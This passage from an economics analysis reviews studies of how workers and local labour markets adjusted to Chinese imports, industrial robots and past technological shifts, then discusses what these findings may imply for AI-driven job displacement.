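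More exposed places ended up with more jobs than they would otherwise have had, but a smaller share of their residents were in work because their populations grew by a larger percentage than their jobs did. The 2019 estimate for that share is uncertain. Suppose a place had 100 working-age residents and 70 jobs. If exposure adds 2.1 jobs and 5 residents, which is about the increase Autor and colleagues found, the share in work falls from 70% to 69%.

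The jobs recovery took more than a decade, and most of the growth came after 2014, long after the surge in imports had slowed in 2007. The new jobs were largely in relatively low-paying services, such as shops, hotels and schools, and most went to people other than the displaced workers. Many went to young adults who had been children in 2000, and many others to immigrants starting their first American job.

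Autor and colleagues also followed everyone who had worked in manufacturing in 2000. Of every 1,000 such workers in a more exposed place, about 10 fewer were in work by 2010. By 2019 the figures were:

- 12 fewer in local manufacturing
- 16 fewer working in another area
- 25 more in other local jobs

This leaves only about 3 fewer in work, so employment had mostly recovered, but pay had not recovered in the same way. Workers who started in the lowest-paid third were less likely to have reached the top third, and those who started in the middle third were more likely to have fallen to the bottom. Workers from well-paying industries were mostly back in work, but more of them were in industries that pay similar workers less.

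Manufacturing workers in exposed areas became less likely to take a job elsewhere, although economists had expected people to move away from places that lost their factories. Autor and colleagues suggest that lower house prices may have encouraged them to stay. They also suggest that pensions and public health insurance for retired workers brought money into these places, which would explain some of the growth in healthcare jobs.

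The figures per 1,000 workers look small because they compare more exposed places with less exposed ones and average over everyone in manufacturing, including people who kept their jobs. They understate the effect on workers whose factories closed.

### Robots and jobs that no longer lead anywhere

Technology can also harm workers who keep their jobs, by removing better jobs they might have moved into. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, measured this with 18 million American résumés from 2000 to 2017. They calculated a "career value" for each occupation and area, which is the present value of the career earnings a worker there can expect, including from jobs she may move to later.

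Someone who earns $40,000 and has a 10% chance of moving next year to a job that pays $60,000 has expected pay of $42,000 next year. If her chance of moving falls to 5%, her expected pay falls to $41,000, although her current pay hasn't changed. Between 2000 and 2016, higher wages added about $16,100 to the average career value, but fewer routes to better-paid jobs reduced it by $12,500.

Robots explain part of that loss. Petrova and colleagues compared areas whose industries used different numbers of robots, and used robot adoption in Europe to separate the technology's effect from local conditions. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. About two thirds of the fall came from lower wages and one third from fewer moves into better-paid occupations.

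Workers with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most, and a college degree gave only limited protection. More experienced workers lost less, unlike the older telephone operators. This difference makes sense because the robot study covers everyone in an area, including people who kept their jobs, and workers near the end of their careers have fewer promotions left to lose. The study provides little evidence about what happens to those workers if they are dismissed.

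The measure of robot exposure is based on each area's mix of industries, not on counts of robots in its factories. The résumés come from people looking for work through job boards, so they may represent factory workers poorly. Still, the finding gives some support to Heck's warning to the Senate about workers who keep their jobs but lose the chance to move to the next one.

### Why some transitions are faster

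Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, argue that how quickly workers shift to growing occupations depends on how different the new work is from the old. If the growing occupations use skills that workers already have, people of all ages can move into them. If the skills are very different, experienced workers mostly stay where they are, and the occupations grow only as young people enter the workforce.

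Adjustment can be much slower when only new workers can enter a growing occupation. Suppose an occupation employs 10% of workers and a new technology means it should employ 20%. If workers of all ages can move, the change may take a few years. Now suppose only new workers can enter the occupation, and 20% of them do. If people work for 40 years, a quarter of the workforce is replaced every ten years, so the occupation's share will be 12.5% after ten years and 15% after twenty. It won't reach 20% until the last of the original workers retires, after 40 years.

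While too few people have the skills an occupation needs, employers pay more for them, and the higher pay speeds up the adjustment by attracting more newcomers. If 30% of newcomers choose the occupation instead of 20%, its share of workers reaches 20% after twenty years instead of forty. In the model, greater differences in skills produce a larger early rise in pay, a slower rise in employment and a wider gap between the choices of young and old workers.

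The three economists used census data on American men to compare the spread of electrical machinery and assembly lines from 1900 to 1940 with the spread of computing from 1980 to 2019. After 1900, employment in the occupations most connected with manufacturing rose quickly, while relative pay in manufacturing hardly changed. After 1980, pay in computing-intensive occupations rose within ten years, but their share of employment didn't rise until after 2000.

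Age also mattered more in the computing episode. Men under 30 responded only 21% more strongly than older men in the manufacturing episode, but 124% more strongly in the computing episode, where the older men's response was too small to distinguish from zero. Adão and colleagues found in a German survey that older and younger workers in the same occupations used computers about equally, so the gap didn't arise simply because computers suited the young better.

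To measure how different the work was, they described each occupation by its mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks, and calculated

distance = Σ x log(x ÷ y)

where x and y are the shares of each kind of task in two occupations. Suppose a farm labourer's work is 60% manual, 30% routine and 10% cognitive, and a machine operator's is 40%, 50% and 10%. The distance is 0.09. A secretary's work might be 10% manual, 60% routine and 30% cognitive, and a programmer's 5%, 25% and 70%, which gives a distance of 0.34. These shares are invented, but the real data show the same pattern. The occupations that grew after 1980 were further from the rest of the economy than those that grew after 1900.

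Describing a job by three kinds of task is crude, and the researchers had to apply modern task ratings to the occupations of 1900. Other differences between the two periods could also have mattered. Adão and colleagues point out that several of these differences should have made the earlier change slower, since many workers had to move from the countryside to a city. This strengthens their case, though two episodes are too few to prove a general rule.

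The theory supports using similarity scores to predict how fast a workforce adjusts. It is less useful for displaced workers, because everyone in the model has a job and chooses only which kind of work to do. A shorter distance between occupations makes a new one easier to enter, but the model doesn't include employers who prefer younger workers.

### The cases compared

A dash in the table means that the study didn't measure that clock.

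| Case | Decline of the old work | Recovery of the workers | Rebalancing of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass layoffs, US, from the 1970s | Sudden, one firm at a time | Losses of about 25% a year; 1.4 to 2.8 years' pay over 20 years | – |
| Changing computer skills, US | Jobs changed rather than vanished | Explains about 45% of earnings losses after job loss | – |
| Telephone operators, US, 1920–40 | Overnight in each city, about 60 years nationally | Up to ten years later, fewer in work and lower-paid occupations | Within about a decade, through young women entering other jobs |
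| Declining occupations, Sweden, 1985–2013 | At least 25% over about 30 years | 2–5% of earnings lost over 28 years; 8–11% for the lowest paid | – |
| Chinese imports, US, 2000–19 | Import surge slowed after 2007, but factory jobs were still falling in 2019 | Employment mostly back after 19 years, often in worse-paid industries | More than ten years, through young people and immigrants |
| Industrial robots, US, 2000–16 | – | Career value down 1.5% per extra robot per 1,000 workers | – |
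| Factory technology, US, 1900–40 | – | Older men moved into the new work | Fast, with large gains by 1920 |
| Computing, US, 1980–2019 | – | Older men barely moved into the new work | Slow, with gains only after 2000 |

Several rows have gaps because most studies measure only one or two of the adjustment times. In the cases where a study covers both the affected workers and the wider workforce, such as telephone operators and Chinese imports, the workforce adjusted mainly through people who had never held the lost jobs.

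### What carries over to AI

The main reason to expect a harder adjustment this time is that AI can spread faster. AT&T had to install switching equipment and hand out new telephones in every city, whereas an employer can give AI software to all its offices at once. Manning and Aguirre cite surveys in which the share of American workers using language models rose from 30% in December 2024 to 38% a year later. The dial telephone took more than ten years to reach a similar share of the Bell network.

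AI looks less disruptive than the dial telephone, which replaced the operator on every local call, because a worker who uses a chatbot usually still has her job. Employers also have to reorganise work before they can do without people. The historical studies don't settle whether AI will displace workers as abruptly. In the 2022 revision of their paper, written before the release of ChatGPT, Feigenbaum and Gross thought it unlikely that 2% of local jobs would again vanish with so little warning.

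The speed of job losses matters because only so many workers retire each year. About 34% of American secretaries are 55 or older, so if employers replaced none of those who retired, the occupation could shrink by roughly a third in ten years without a layoff. The steepest falls that BLS projects for office occupations by 2035, such as 34% for word processors and typists, are close to that limit. If employers cut a third of secretary jobs in three years, only about a tenth of secretaries would retire in that time, and the remaining cuts would have to come from people quitting or losing their jobs. The simulated automation shock described earlier takes about ten years, so it doesn't cover such a case.

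*Too fast to adjust* presents a model in which faster job losses cause permanent harm even if the total number of jobs lost is the same. Displaced workers need retraining, but only so many can retrain at once. Suppose a region can retrain 100 people a year and 1,000 lose their jobs. If the losses are spread over ten years, nobody waits long. If they all happen within two years, 800 people are still waiting at the end of the second year, and the last of them wait another eight. In the model, some of those who wait give up and leave the labour force for good. This result depends on retraining being necessary, and the evidence that federal retraining raises earnings is weak. But employers can also take on only so many people from other occupations each year, which could cause similar delays.

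AI may also affect more of the jobs that displaced workers could move to. The young women who could no longer become telephone operators went into office work, where mechanical switching had little effect. Most of the jobs closest to a secretary's are also exposed to AI. Petrova and colleagues expect that, if AI follows the pattern of robots, displaced white-collar workers could compete for other positions and disrupt careers across the service economy.

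Work that AI can't easily do would still be available, and evidence from places exposed to Chinese imports suggests that it would grow. However, most of the growth in those places was in low-paid services. A secretary who took a large pay cut to move into one of those jobs would still count as stranded, so using employment to measure recovery from earlier shocks overstates how well workers adjusted.

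The average AI-exposed worker has more savings and schooling than factory workers had in 2000. Clerical workers tend to have less savings, but their jobs are spread across enough places that few towns would lose their main employer, as factory towns did. Schooling is a less certain advantage. Manning and Aguirre cite one study in which displaced workers with bachelor's degrees took pay cuts of 20%, compared with 3% for people who hadn't finished high school, and another in which more educated workers had smaller losses.

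Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025), in *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change*, suggest that workers may be able to use language models with the skills they already have, which would make adjustment faster than it was with computing. More advanced applications might need rare skills, and adjustment would then depend on young workers again. The first possibility seems more convincing for people who keep their jobs. A secretary can learn to use a chatbot in a few days, but that doesn't qualify her to be a paralegal, and if everyone can learn it just as quickly, it won't set her apart from other applicants.

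Even technology that makes workers more productive can harm experienced ones. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Kogan and colleagues, who found that such technologies had almost no effect on younger workers' earnings but reduced older workers' earnings, a gap of 1.7 percentage points. One likely reason is that new tools make some existing expertise less valuable. If AI has the same effect, an AI-complementary job could be a good move for a 25-year-old but a disappointing one for someone with thirty years of experience in the old way of working.

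The workforce may already have begun to shift away from jobs exposed to AI. In the payroll data described earlier, employment among the youngest workers has fallen in those jobs and risen in others since late 2022, though AI may not be the cause. Young women made a similar shift when the operators' jobs disappeared, but many of today's young people would presumably have preferred the jobs that employers stopped offering.
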